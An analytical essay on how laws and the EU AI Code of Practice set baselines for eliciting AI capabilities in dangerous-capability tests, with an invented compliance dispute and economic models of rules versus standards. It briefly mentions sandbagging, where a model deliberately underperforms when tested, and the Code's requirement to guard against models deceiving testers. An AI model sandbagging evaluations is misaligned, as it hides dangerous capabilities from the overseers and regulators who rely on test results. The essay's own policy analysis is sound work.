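# Prescribed elicitation protocols as a baseline for AI compliance disputes

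## Elicitation, and how a dispute over it arises

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models run such tests before release, and government institutes and private evaluators also run some. The tester usually gives the model a batch of tasks, counts how many it completes and compares the count with a threshold. If the count is above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Laws in the European Union and California now impose duties related to these tests, so a regulator or a court may have to decide how hard a tester should try to draw out a model's abilities, a question that used to be left to engineers.

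The tester's effort matters because a score depends on both the model and the set-up. A model that fails a hacking task in a single reply may complete it if it can run commands in a terminal, keep notes in a file and try again after each error. The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, is the software that makes this possible, together with the instructions and limits the model works under. Elicitation is the work a tester does to bring out the most a model can do in a test. It can mean better prompts, a better harness, more computing time, or fine-tuning, which is further training, for example on similar tasks or to stop the model from refusing. Definitions vary slightly, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its own.

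A high score is fairly easy to interpret. Unless the answer leaked or the scorer was faulty, the model can do the task. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or the testing may have failed to draw it out. The second case is called under-elicitation, and it means the score understates the model's capability. The causes are mostly ordinary, such as a small budget, an old harness, or a tester who knows machine learning well but network security badly. A less ordinary cause is sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs below its ability when tested. More computing time may not fix sandbagging, and it is harder to blame a developer for it than for a small budget.

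No tester can rule out under-elicitation, since there is always another prompt to try. The legal question can therefore only be whether the tester tried hard enough, and answering it requires a baseline level of testing against which to judge the developer's conduct. A law, code or standard can set the baseline in advance, as a testing method or a minimum effort (a prescribed protocol), or it can require "adequate" testing and leave someone to decide later what that meant.

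### An invented dispute

In this invented example, a developer tests a model before release. It runs the model as an agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, on 40 cyber tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is a rough measure of computing effort.) The agent solves 8 tasks, or 20%. The developer's own policy calls for special safeguards at 50% or above, so it releases the model without them. Six months later, a regulator re-tests the same model in a newer harness, allows 100 million tokens per attempt, and finds that it solves 24 tasks, or 60%. The dispute is over whether the developer's test was adequate.

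Chance alone is a poor explanation of the gap. If the 40 tasks are a sample of a wider class, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 35% for the developer's result and about 45% to 74% for the regulator's, so the two do not overlap. But the regulator's interval includes 50%, so the developer could fairly reply that even the re-test leaves some doubt about whether the model is above the threshold.

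A harder problem is that the regulator changed the harness and the budget at the same time. Nobody has run the old harness with 100 million tokens, or the new one with 10 million. If the old harness solves 22 tasks with the larger budget, the developer could have found the capability before release by using ten times as many tokens, 4 billion instead of 400 million for one pass through the tasks. If it solves 9, nearly all the gain depends on the newer harness, and the dispute becomes whether a comparable harness existed at the time and whether the developer could have built one. Until someone runs the missing tests, the 60% is good evidence that the model has the capability but weak evidence that the developer could have found it before release.

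The developer can point out that the new harness may include web search, and that someone may have published solutions to several of the tasks in the meantime. It might add that it judged the budget by what attackers were spending at the time. The regulator can reply that attackers also get better harnesses, that a released model stays in use for longer than six months, and that a careful tester would have left a margin for this. An expert could defend each of these positions. When the developer sees the regulator's letter, it wishes a document had specified beforehand how much testing was enough.

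### What a protocol can fix, and what following it can prove

A prescribed elicitation protocol can specify the effort, the method, the testers' qualifications or the pass mark, and each choice leaves a different part of the dispute unresolved.

| What the protocol fixes | A clause that would bear on the 40-task case | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | At least 50 million tokens per attempt | Whether the harness made good use of them |
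| Method | A named harness, plus fine-tuning against refusals | Whether the budget was large enough |
| Testers' qualifications | Two testers with several years' work in offensive security | Whether they tried hard enough on this model |
| Pass mark | Safeguards apply from 50% of tasks | Whether 20% was a fair measure of the model |

Effort is the easiest of these to check, because the logs record it, and probably the easiest to satisfy in bad faith, because an agent in a poor harness can use 50 million tokens without making progress. A clause on qualifications goes out of date more slowly but gives the regulator little to verify beyond a CV. A pass mark without a stated effort lets the developer choose how strict it is, because solving half the tasks with 10 million tokens is a different threshold from solving half with 100 million.

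Compliance with the protocol could carry different legal weight. If it is conclusive, the case about the developer's testing ends once its logs show that it complied. The regulator's 24 tasks may still be a reason to demand safeguards from now on, but they cannot make the earlier test a breach. If compliance creates a rebuttable presumption, the regulator must prove that the testing was inadequate despite the protocol, and the missing run of the old harness with the larger budget could be decisive. If compliance is one piece of evidence, the court weighs it with everything else, including what other developers were doing that month. If it only mitigates, the breach stands and the fine is smaller.

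In law, a safe harbour is a rule that protects a developer from liability or penalty, wholly or partly, if it followed stated steps. Giving compliance with the protocol conclusive weight creates a complete safe harbour, and treating it as mitigation creates a partial one, so the term alone tells a developer little. The term also leaves open how to treat a developer who departed from the protocol and tested better, for example with 5 million tokens per attempt in a much stronger harness. A protocol can protect developers who follow it without counting against those who don't, but the drafters have to decide whether departing from it should count against a developer.

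### Rules, standards and the incentive to test

Legal economists have studied the choice between a written minimum and a general duty for decades, usually with accidents and pollution as examples. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defined a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards by whoever judges the act. He treated a law's level of detail as a separate question. "At least 50 million tokens per attempt" and a forty-page testing manual are both rules. "Adequate elicitation" is a standard, and would be even if the statute listed a dozen factors for the judge to consider.

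The timing determines who pays to find out what good conduct is. The regulator pays for a rule once, in advance, whereas under a standard every developer pays to guess and the regulator pays again in each case it decides. A rule is therefore worth its cost when many people do much the same thing repeatedly, as drivers do. Frontier AI fits that condition poorly, because there are few developers and their models differ from one another. Kaplow's second consideration favors rules, because conduct is more likely to reflect a rule that people could read beforehand than a standard that gets its content only after they have acted. In the invented case, a rule requiring 100 million tokens might have revealed the capability before release, but a rule requiring 10 million would have produced exactly the test that the developer ran.

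A vague duty to test can lead developers to test too little, because nobody knows how much is required, or far too much, out of fear. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that either can happen. Their model has a single variable, x, for conduct that benefits the defendant and imposes expected costs on others. For example, a railway that runs more trains, or spends less on spark arresters, raises the risk of setting fire to the fields beside the track. Here, let x be the amount of testing a developer skips, B(x) the saving, and L(x) the expected harm. The best level for society, x*, is where skipping slightly more testing saves exactly as much as it adds in expected harm, so that B′(x*) = L′(x*).

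If everyone knows that the legal limit lies at x*, a profit-maximising developer goes exactly that far. Now suppose it learns where the limit lies only after it has acted. Write F(x) for the probability that a developer who skips x will be liable, and let a liable developer pay for the whole of the expected harm. Its payoff is B(x) − F(x)L(x). At the best level of testing, the effect of skipping a little more is

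[1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*) − F′(x*)·L(x*)

The first part is positive because the developer may get away with skipping tests, which makes skipping more attractive. The second part is negative because each extra bit of testing lowers the chance of having to pay anything. When the second part is larger, the developer tests too much.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the best level one day of testing costs €500,000 and prevents €500,000 of expected harm, and that €10 million of expected harm remains. The developer thinks the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within 10 days either side of the best level. Then F is one half, and each day skipped raises the chance of liability by 5 percentage points. Skipping a day changes the developer's payoff by €250,000 − €500,000, a loss of €250,000, so it over-tests. If the band widens to 25 days either side of the same centre, a skipped day raises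 the chance of liability by only 2 percentage points. Skipping a day then changes the payoff by €250,000 − €200,000, a gain of €50,000, so the developer under-tests. Calfee and Craswell made this point against earlier writers who had supposed that errors in both directions would cancel out.

These results also depend on the penalty. If a liable developer pays only for the harm that its breach added, vagueness no longer encourages over-testing and leads only to too little care. A fine for poor testing is likely to resemble a flat sum more than a bill for damage. Their formula for the right flat sum is L′(x*)/F′(x*). With the invented numbers, this gives €10 million for the narrow band and €25 million for the wide one. A regulator that cannot impose the larger fine has good reason to narrow the band, and a protocol is the obvious way to do it.

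The four legal weights affect different parts of this calculation. Conclusive weight reduces the chance of liability to zero for anyone who meets the protocol. A presumption lowers that chance, and treating compliance as evidence generally lowers it by less. Mitigation reduces the fine without changing the chance of liability.

Developers have their own reason to want clear rules, even where vague ones would hardly change how much they test. In Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, uncertainty hurts a firm by raising the chance that the regulator will disapprove, and a small change in effort cannot make up for this. Uncertainty also makes a given effort more likely to exceed the legal demand by a wide margin, but the firm gains nothing from that. The result holds when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely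 to bring enforcement (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). Baker and Raskolnikov use it to explain why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. A developer's support for a testing code therefore does not show that the code is lax.

Clear rules have a drawback, which the Harvard economist Steven Shavell modeled in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). The paper compares two controls on risky activity, a minimum level of precaution that everyone must meet and liability for harm afterwards. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets the same minimum for all. Under regulation alone, everyone does exactly the minimum, which is too much for the safest parties and too little for the most dangerous. Liability gives parties a reason to do more, and that reason is stronger for riskier parties,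 up to the limit of their assets.

In his numerical example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best minimum spending on care is $86.12. If the parties are also liable, have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a suit when they do harm, the best minimum falls to $70. The lower minimum is safe because only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend just $70, and liability leads all the others to spend more.

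A complete defence removes the liability but keeps the low minimum, so everybody stops at $70, including the party that could cause $100,000 of harm. Shavell observed that, as a general legal principle, meeting a regulatory requirement does not give immunity from liability, and his model gives a reason to keep that principle. The effect may be worse for capability tests than in his example, because testing produces information that the developer may prefer not to have. Suppose meeting a 10-million-token minimum is a complete defence, and a developer suspects that 100 million tokens would take its model past 50%. The larger run would give the developer no further legal protection, and if it confirmed the suspicion, the developer would have to pay for safeguards or delay the release.

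How strong that argument is depends on how strong the displaced liability would have been. Shavell found that liability adds little or nothing to regulation where harm could far exceed a firm's assets or victims could not trace it to its source. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, the best minimum in his example returns to $86.12, and nobody does more than it requires. Harm from a misused AI model could well be very large in the worst case and hard to attribute. A safe harbour would then give away less than it first seems to, but the minimum ought to be high because it alone would make developers take care. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative cost and who knows more about the risk. The developer usually knows its own model better, but a public institute that has tested many developers' models may know better how far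 scores tend to rise with effort.

Partial protection may reward ineffective compliance structures. Kimberly D. Krawiec found that American law, in areas from environmental regulation to health care, reduces or eliminates liability for organisations that can show "effective" internal compliance structures, although little evidence suggests that these structures prevent misconduct. She argued that they may serve largely as window-dressing. The same criticism applies to a protocol that credits a developer for having a testing department and a written procedure, but less so to one that requires logs of what the agent did in each attempt.

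How specific the law should be may also change with time. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), an article on regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), considers how specific the requirement for each safety practice should be at most, and who should specify it. One of the nine practices it covers is model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

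The framework suits elicitation because effort, method, qualifications and pass mark need not become rules at the same time. A regulator can sensibly set a token budget once it knows roughly where extra tokens stop raising scores. Until then, any legally binding figure is a guess. It matters just as much who sets the figure. A legislature may take years to amend a statute, whereas an agency or a standards body can often revise an annex sooner. Developers could revise their own practice in weeks, but they are also the ones the figure is meant to bind. If a statute had set the 10 million tokens in the invented case, the developer would have had its certainty. But six months later, the regulator would have had only a token budget chosen before the newer harness existed to weigh against the 60% score.

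## The hours target in the second draft of the EU Code of Practice

In December 2024 the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice tried to set a minimum effort for elicitation, measured in engineering hours rather than tokens. They withdrew the figure less than three months later. The Code exists because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to test them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It would serve as a bridge until a harmonised standard for these models existed. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, picked thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, which covered elicitation, and Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups on technical safeguards and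 governance. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) put the number of participants at around 1,000.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, covered elicitation in one sentence. Developers that signed the Code would test with a "best-in-class level of capability elicitation" to draw out a model's capabilities fully and reduce the risk of underestimating them. The sentence mentioned compute and engineering budgets but gave no amounts, and the draft did not define "best-in-class". The drafters listed several open questions, including what might determine "whether an evaluation was thorough enough".

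The drafters planned to use key performance indicators (KPIs) to show whether a developer had met a given measure. The first draft had none for elicitation, and the drafters attributed gaps of this kind to lack of time. Hours of work are a proxy for good testing, and the drafters had already set a principle that indicators should be specific and hard to circumvent, and should avoid proxy metrics where possible.

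### Measure 10.4

Feedback on the first draft closed on 28 November, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* appeared on 19 December. The chairs had received 354 survey responses. They made most of their changes to the part on testing in response to requests to define key terms. Measure 10.4, on elicitation, grew from one sentence to most of a page.

The second draft replaced "best-in-class" with "state-of-the-art". A developer's elicitation would count as state-of-the-art when its combination of techniques matched the best-known combination for the model under test or for comparable models. The comparison covered the developer's internal techniques and any documented, reproducible techniques from outside. A developer therefore could not give its safety testers a weaker harness than its product team had, or ignore a better one that anybody could download, but it did not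 have to match a rival's secret methods.

The measure's examples of elicitation techniques included fine-tuning, prompts, tools, switching off safeguards, using a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not learned to refuse requests, and reading the model's logits, the raw scores from which it picks each next token. Developers would also give testers enough computing time for long and repeated runs, and enough staff to spot software bugs or refusals that lower a score. They would only "strive" to use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging.

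Elicitation under the measure was supposed to minimise underestimation and also to match what people misusing the model could realistically achieve. These aims can conflict, because a tester who copies a modestly skilled attacker will sometimes stop well short of what the model can do. The draft left the choice between them to the developer.

The second draft required developers to roughly match the elicitation effort they spent on their leading non-safety research projects when testing for the most severe risks, and let them reduce it in proportion for lower risks. The reasoning was probably that a company works hard to get the best out of its model when it wants a good score on a coding benchmark or a product that sells, so its commercial work shows what it regards as serious effort. Two indicators set targets for engineering hours spent on elicitation. For tests used as evidence for the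 highest risk tiers, these hours should average 75% of those of the largest internal non-safety project. For lower tiers, the target was 33%.

The drafters labelled these "potential" indicators and called all the KPIs in the draft preliminary. The commitment on gathering evidence had sixteen KPIs. One was that 80% of the tests used for the highest tier be state-of-the-art, and another was that 10% of research hours go to exploratory safety work. Because an indicator tracked a measure and did not replace it, a developer that reached 60% instead of 75% would not automatically have broken the Code, but it would have had to explain the shortfall.

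### What 75% would have meant

For a developer whose largest non-safety project uses 10,000 engineering hours, the targets are 7,500 hours for the highest risk tiers and 3,300 for lower ones. At about 1,800 working hours a year, that is a little over four engineers for a year for the highest tiers and just under two for the lower ones.

It is unclear whether the 7,500 hours cover one test or all of them. The indicator is worded as an average across tests, which suggests a figure for each. A developer with five tests for its highest tier would then need 37,500 hours, almost four times the size of its largest project. If the 7,500 hours are a total, each of the five tests would get 1,500 on average. Because the indicator is an average, a developer with two tests could also put 14,000 hours into the one it expects to pass and 1,000 into the other, and still report 7,500.

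It is also unclear what the 75% is a percentage of. The indicator appears to compare hours of elicitation with all the hours of the project, but the text of the measure compares elicitation only with the project's own elicitation. If 1,000 of the project's 10,000 hours went on prompts and harnesses, and the rest on data, training and infrastructure, the top target would be 7,500 hours on the indicator's wording but 750 on the measure's.

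The choice of comparison project matters just as much. The measure refers to "leading" research projects and the indicator to the "largest" project, which may not be the same. The draft did not say who would choose, so the developer would have made the first choice and could have lowered its target by dividing one big project into four on paper. The draft also did not give a period over which to count hours, which matters because training a model may take many months and testing it a few weeks.

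Since 2024 it has also become less certain how much work an engineering hour represents. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own and measures code, not time. Suppose agents build and debug the test harness, so that people spend 1,500 hours instead of 7,500 on the same set of runs. Against a comparison project of 10,000 hours, the indicator drops from 75% to 15%, although the testing is no worse. If agents save the same share of work on the comparison project, its hours fall to 2,000 and the ratio returns to 75%. A relative target can therefore still work if automation affects both projects equally, but it fails when one is automated first.

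Counting the agents' time would not help, because a hundred agents running day and night would log 2,400 hours a day and pass 7,500 hours early on the fourth day, whether or not their work had revealed anything.

### Why the drafters withdrew the figures

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published on 11 March, had no KPIs, and the chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. They described most of the indicators as "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a developer could hit the target while defeating its purpose. They gave different reasons for dropping the hours target, writing in the notes to the draft that counting engineering hours "seemed inappropriate for the size and organisational structure of many" developers and "would not be sufficient either".

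The first half of that explanation agrees with *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He thought large companies that already took reasonable steps on safety could meet nearly all of the draft's rules for the riskiest models by hiring at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. He named the hours target as the main exception. He suspected that the drafters had imagined a company with many projects of similar size, whereas the largest may employ dozens or even hundreds of people to train the next model. He wrote that at 75%, a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work. He added that safety work and other work are, and should be, mixed together, so dividing the hours between them is artificial and harmful. He advised scrapping the two indicators.

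Brundage's estimate of "nearly double" is right for some companies and too high for others. Suppose 200 engineers work on the largest project for six months, at 900 hours each. That makes 180,000 hours, and the target is 135,000, or 150 engineers for the same six months. A company with 1,000 engineers would have to hire 15% more or move 150 from other work. A start-up whose 20 engineers all work on its one model would need 15 more, which is close to Brundage's estimate. Several other indicators set a lower target or none for small firms, but the hours target had no such exception.

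Industry made a different complaint. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that a set percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods and give developers less reason to automate work such as red-teaming. It asked for measures that focus on outcomes and let each developer choose its methods. It also objected to reports every six months and to a duty to give outside evaluators time, computing power and engineering support on request, so it clearly had an interest in lighter duties. Its point about automation is still sound, and the rise of coding agents has strengthened it.

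The call for outcomes is harder to accept. The outcome that matters in a test of dangerous capability is how close the score came to what the model can really do, and nobody knows that on the day of the test. It can be measured only later, when a re-test shows how much the first test missed. The third draft moved a little in this direction. The second draft had called for a "considerable" safety margin between test results and the point at which safeguards apply, to allow for under-elicitation and later improvements. The third called for the margin to also reflect how accurate similar past assessments had been.

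None of these critics denied that vagueness has drawbacks. Brundage gave an argument for indicators when he discussed the second draft's promise to work towards giving evaluators deeper access to a model's internals. He doubted that this promise would have much effect without a KPI or a clear incentive to do more than the minimum. The same doubt applies to a promise of good elicitation. A figure tied to the developer's own projects also has an advantage over a fixed number of tokens, because it rises as companies invest more. An auditor can also check hours from staff records, though only roughly.

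The third draft drew criticism from the opposite side. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, warned that the influence of large US technology companies could result in a document that merely legitimises what companies already do. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, found that the draft had moved further from the spirit of the AI Act. Both were judging the draft as a whole, and CAIDP was mainly worried about transparency, so neither criticism is evidence of support for the hours target. Küsters's warning does apply to the elicitation measure, though. Once the hours target was removed, the measure depended on the meaning of "state of the art", which the drafters now defined partly by industry consensus. If most developers under-elicit, that consensus sets a low standard.

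Twelve digital-industry associations were also dissatisfied. They called the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step and found its reporting duties too heavy, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The drafters had focused on reporting when they gave up the indicators.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
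|---|---|---|---|
| Level of elicitation | "Best-in-class", undefined | State of the art, assumed if techniques match the best-known combination | State of the art, proportionate to the risk |
| Aim | Draw out capabilities fully | Avoid underestimation; match realistic misuse | Find the upper limit of current and foreseeable capabilities; match realistic misuse |
| Figure for effort | None | 75% and 33% of the hours of the largest non-safety project | None required; 20 business days given as an example of enough time |
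| Repeat testing | At least every six months after release | Every six months, with a review of the test methods as often | When certain events call for it |

The drafters still used some numbers in the third draft. They added that 20 business days could indicate that testers had enough time for most risks, and they set out qualifications for testing teams, such as three years' applied work in a relevant field. These figures are far easier to meet than the hours target. A team of five working full time for 20 days puts in 800 hours, and reaching 7,500 in the same period would take 47 people. The 20 days were meant to show that testers had not been rushed, whereas the 75% was meant to make safety testing compete for engineers with a company's most important work.

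The objections to the hours target are strong, but most concern the use of hours as the measure. A rule that safety testers get at least the tokens per attempt and the best harness that the developer used for the benchmark scores in its launch announcement would keep the comparison with commercial effort, and compliance could be checked from logs. It would not require dividing staff into safety and non-safety. It would do little about a developer whose commercial testing was poor, and it would miss fine-tuning for dangerous tasks, which has no commercial equivalent. None of the three drafts contains such a rule, though the second draft's requirement to match the best internal techniques comes fairly close.

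The drafters replaced the fixed six-month re-evaluation cycle with flexible triggers so that the Code would "not create unnecessary work". The second draft had also required developers to review their test methods at least every six months and to update or drop those that no longer worked well. The third draft's measure on model evaluations omitted this requirement. Brundage had wanted the Code itself to change every quarter.

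### The 40-task dispute under the second draft

Suppose the second draft had become the final Code, and the developer in the hypothetical dispute had signed it. The model scored 20% in the developer's own test and 60% in the regulator's re-test, which used a newer harness and ten times as many tokens.

If the developer's largest non-safety project took 10,000 hours, its lawyers would first ask which target applied. The 75% target, or 7,500 hours, is for tests "used as evidence for the highest risk tiers". The regulator would say that a test of whether the model has reached the highest tier is evidence for that tier, whatever the score. The developer could answer that a score of 20% puts the model in a lower tier, so 3,300 hours were enough. On that reading, a weak test that produces a low score would also lower the target for hours, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

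Even knowing that the developer had spent 7,500 hours would not help much in explaining the gap, because raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens takes a lot of computing power but perhaps only an afternoon of an engineer's time. The developer could have met the hours target in full and still run the same test that scored 20%.

The rest of Measure 10.4 would matter more to the case than the hours target. If somebody had published the newer harness before the release, or the developer's own coding team was already using it, the developer had not matched the best-known combination of techniques. If the harness appeared afterwards, or the regulator had built it privately, the developer had a good defence on the choice of harness. The token budget falls under the separate duty to provide enough computing power for long runs. The regulator's best evidence that the developer breached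 that duty would be a high score from the missing run, which would combine the old harness with the larger budget.

The safety margin would probably not have caught a score of 20%, because that would have taken a margin of at least 30 points below the developer's 50% threshold, and the word "considerable" does not clearly require that much. The six-month rules might have helped later, because by the time of the re-test the developer would have been due to evaluate the model again and review its methods. If it had done neither, the regulator could have alleged a breach without showing that the original test was poor. Meeting all these requirements would still not have settled the matter in the developer's favour, because the preamble stated that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

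The hours figure could also rank a worse test above a better one. If the developer spent 7,500 hours improving its own harness but overlooked a better one that was free to download, it would reach 75% of the hours target and fail the comparison of techniques. A competitor might take the best harness available from its coding team, adapt it in 500 hours and run every task with 100 million tokens. It would have tested better but reached only 5% of the target.

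## What the final EU Code of Practice requires of elicitation

The European Commission published the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025 without the hours target or any other binding figure for effort. Most of the testing rules in its Safety and Security chapter are in Appendix 3. Developers that sign the Code must follow the appendix in full when they assess a model before release and when later events call for a new assessment. Between these assessments they run lighter tests, some of them automated, to which the appendix does not apply. Low scores on the lighter tests are weak evidence, because developers don't have to elicit the model properly when they run them.

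### Appendix 3, requirement by requirement

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to test with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The second draft had only required developers to "strive" to minimise the risk of deception. The appendix gives examples of what a tester can adjust (computing power during the test, rate limits, the harness, tools, fine-tuning and prompts) but does not make any of them compulsory.

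The glossary defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that testers can accurately measure the full range that "can likely be attained". The word "likely" makes the requirement slightly easier to meet, because developers have to find what people could probably get out of the model, which may be less than its theoretical maximum.

Whatever the state of the art, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model and the way the model will be used, for example by giving it an equivalent harness or similar tools. The developer must consider the products it plans for the model and any products it knows of that already use similar models. The second draft let developers choose between matching realistic misuse and avoiding underestimation when the two conflicted. The final text makes the misusers' skill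 level a minimum, so testers can no longer stop there if better techniques exist.

The minimum has a weak point, though, because the developer writes the risk scenarios that determine which attackers it has to match. If those scenarios describe only an amateur with a laptop, the developer doesn't have to match anyone more capable.

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means that results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. The glossary suggests several ways to show it, including large enough samples, close inspection of what the model did in each attempt, and repeated runs that vary individual parts of the set-up. Varying one part at a time would show how much a score depends on the budget or the harness, which the parties to a dispute would want to know. But the glossary only suggests this,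 so a developer can argue that its test is valid without doing it.

Appendix 3.4 covers testers and resources. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. It needs access to the model, which may include the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and a version with the fewest safeguards. It also needs computing power for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The text describes most of these resources only as "adequate".

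Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The second is for a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. That developer must allow for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

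| Subject | What the Code fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Level of elicitation | At least the level of relevant attackers and of expected use | What the state of the art is, and who the relevant attackers are |
| Testers | A mix of technical and subject knowledge; a PhD or three years' relevant work are indications | Whether a given team is good enough |
| Time | Nothing; at least 20 business days is an example that suits most risks and methods | How long a new or difficult test needs |
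| Computing power and staff | Nothing beyond the duty to provide them | What is adequate |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Who qualifies, and how hard the developer must look |
| Report to the AI Office | Due by release, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | How much detail to give on elicitation |
| Records | Ten years for the description of the evaluations | How full the reasons for a choice of method must be |

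The numbers that bind a developer concern reports and records, which an official can check from a file. The numbers closest to measuring effort, the 20 business days and the three years' experience, are illustrations. A developer that allowed its testers 12 days would have to explain why, and one that allowed 20 would have a decent argument that it complied, but neither figure settles the matter. The 20 days also have to cover designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results, so the time left for elicitation may be fairly short.

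### A baseline that moves

The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept among themselves as the best "at any given point in time". It defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". The third draft defined state of the art partly by industry consensus. In the final text, consensus defines only best practice, and Appendix 3.2 requires more than best practice.

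Together, the two definitions raise the standard whenever developers widely adopt a better technique. If one company shows that fine-tuning on similar tasks raises cyber scores, the technique is state of the art. Once its competitors adopt it, it becomes best practice, and the state of the art must go beyond it. Taken literally, developers can never all be at the state of the art, because a method that everybody accepts no longer goes beyond best practice. A sensible regulator would not apply the definitions that strictly, but the text gives no other way to tell how far beyond best practice developers must go.

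The final Code is also less clear about whose methods count. The second draft did not require a developer to match a rival's secret methods, but the final definition has no such limit. A private harness at a competitor or a government institute could count as the forefront of technology even though the developer had no means of copying it. Holding a developer to a method it could not have known about would be strange, and the AI Office could say so in guidance.

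The preamble lets developers use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk. In it, the signatories also agree that alternative, more efficient ways of achieving equal or better safety results deserve recognition as advances in the state of the art. This would help a developer that uses half the usual number of tokens in a much stronger harness, if it can show that its test found at least as much.

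Appendix 3.2 does not specify the date at which to judge the state of the art. The natural reading is the date of the assessment, since a developer cannot use a harness that does not exist yet. Even after release, however, Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable no longer holds. Such grounds include developments that materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods, more computing power for the released model, and access to new tools. The update is due within a "reasonable" time after the developer learns of the ground. Developers must also update the report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

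The Code changes much more slowly than this. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's web copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission for regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", and for emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to continually publish guidance on how to comply in light of new developments. With two years between reviews, a token count written into the Code could easily have outlasted several generations of models, so the drafters' open wording fits the timetable they expected.

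Because the Code leaves the term "state of the art" open, outsiders have some influence over what it requires. Jan and Charbel (2025) pointed out on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, that anyone who improves the state of the art can in theory oblige companies to use their work. They were writing mainly about risk modelling, the step-by-step analysis of how a capability could lead to harm, but they listed model evaluations among the places where the Code uses the term.

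Their argument is in one respect stronger for elicitation. Two risk models are hard to rank, but a researcher who publishes a harness can show that it solves 15 tasks where the old one solved 9. Attackers can download the harness too, so the minimum for misuse may require a developer to match it even if the developer disputes that it is state of the art.

Nobody has the job of declaring what the forefront is. A company can reply that a result on 20 tasks with somebody else's model proves little about its own, and outsiders rarely have the access to fine-tune the leading models or test them without safeguards. Jan and Charbel seem to recognise this problem, because they also recommend workshops and surveys to establish which methods experts regard as best. They argue that if the experts agree, the AI Office could force companies to apply those methods. Without such agreement, every new paper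 makes a developer less certain where the legal limit lies, which can raise or lower its effort, as Calfee and Craswell described.

### A fixed comparison inside the open rule

Appendix 2 comes closer to setting a pass mark. A developer can treat a model as similarly safe to or safer than a "safe reference model" for a given risk if it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. If these conditions are met, the developer need not appoint outside evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also need not provide the six-monthly updates.

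A reference model has usually been through the full assessment, with a report submitted to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can also be used if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. Under the Code, developers are presumed to have this for their own models, so most comparisons will probably be between a developer's new model and its previous one.

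Comparing two models in the same set-up helps because a poor harness holds both back, though it may not do so equally. Suppose an older model solves 9 of 40 tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt, and its successor solves 8. With 100 million tokens, the older model solves 11 and the successor 24, because the successor is much better at long tasks. On the smaller budget the successor looks slightly safer, so the developer could skip the outside evaluation that might have revealed the difference.

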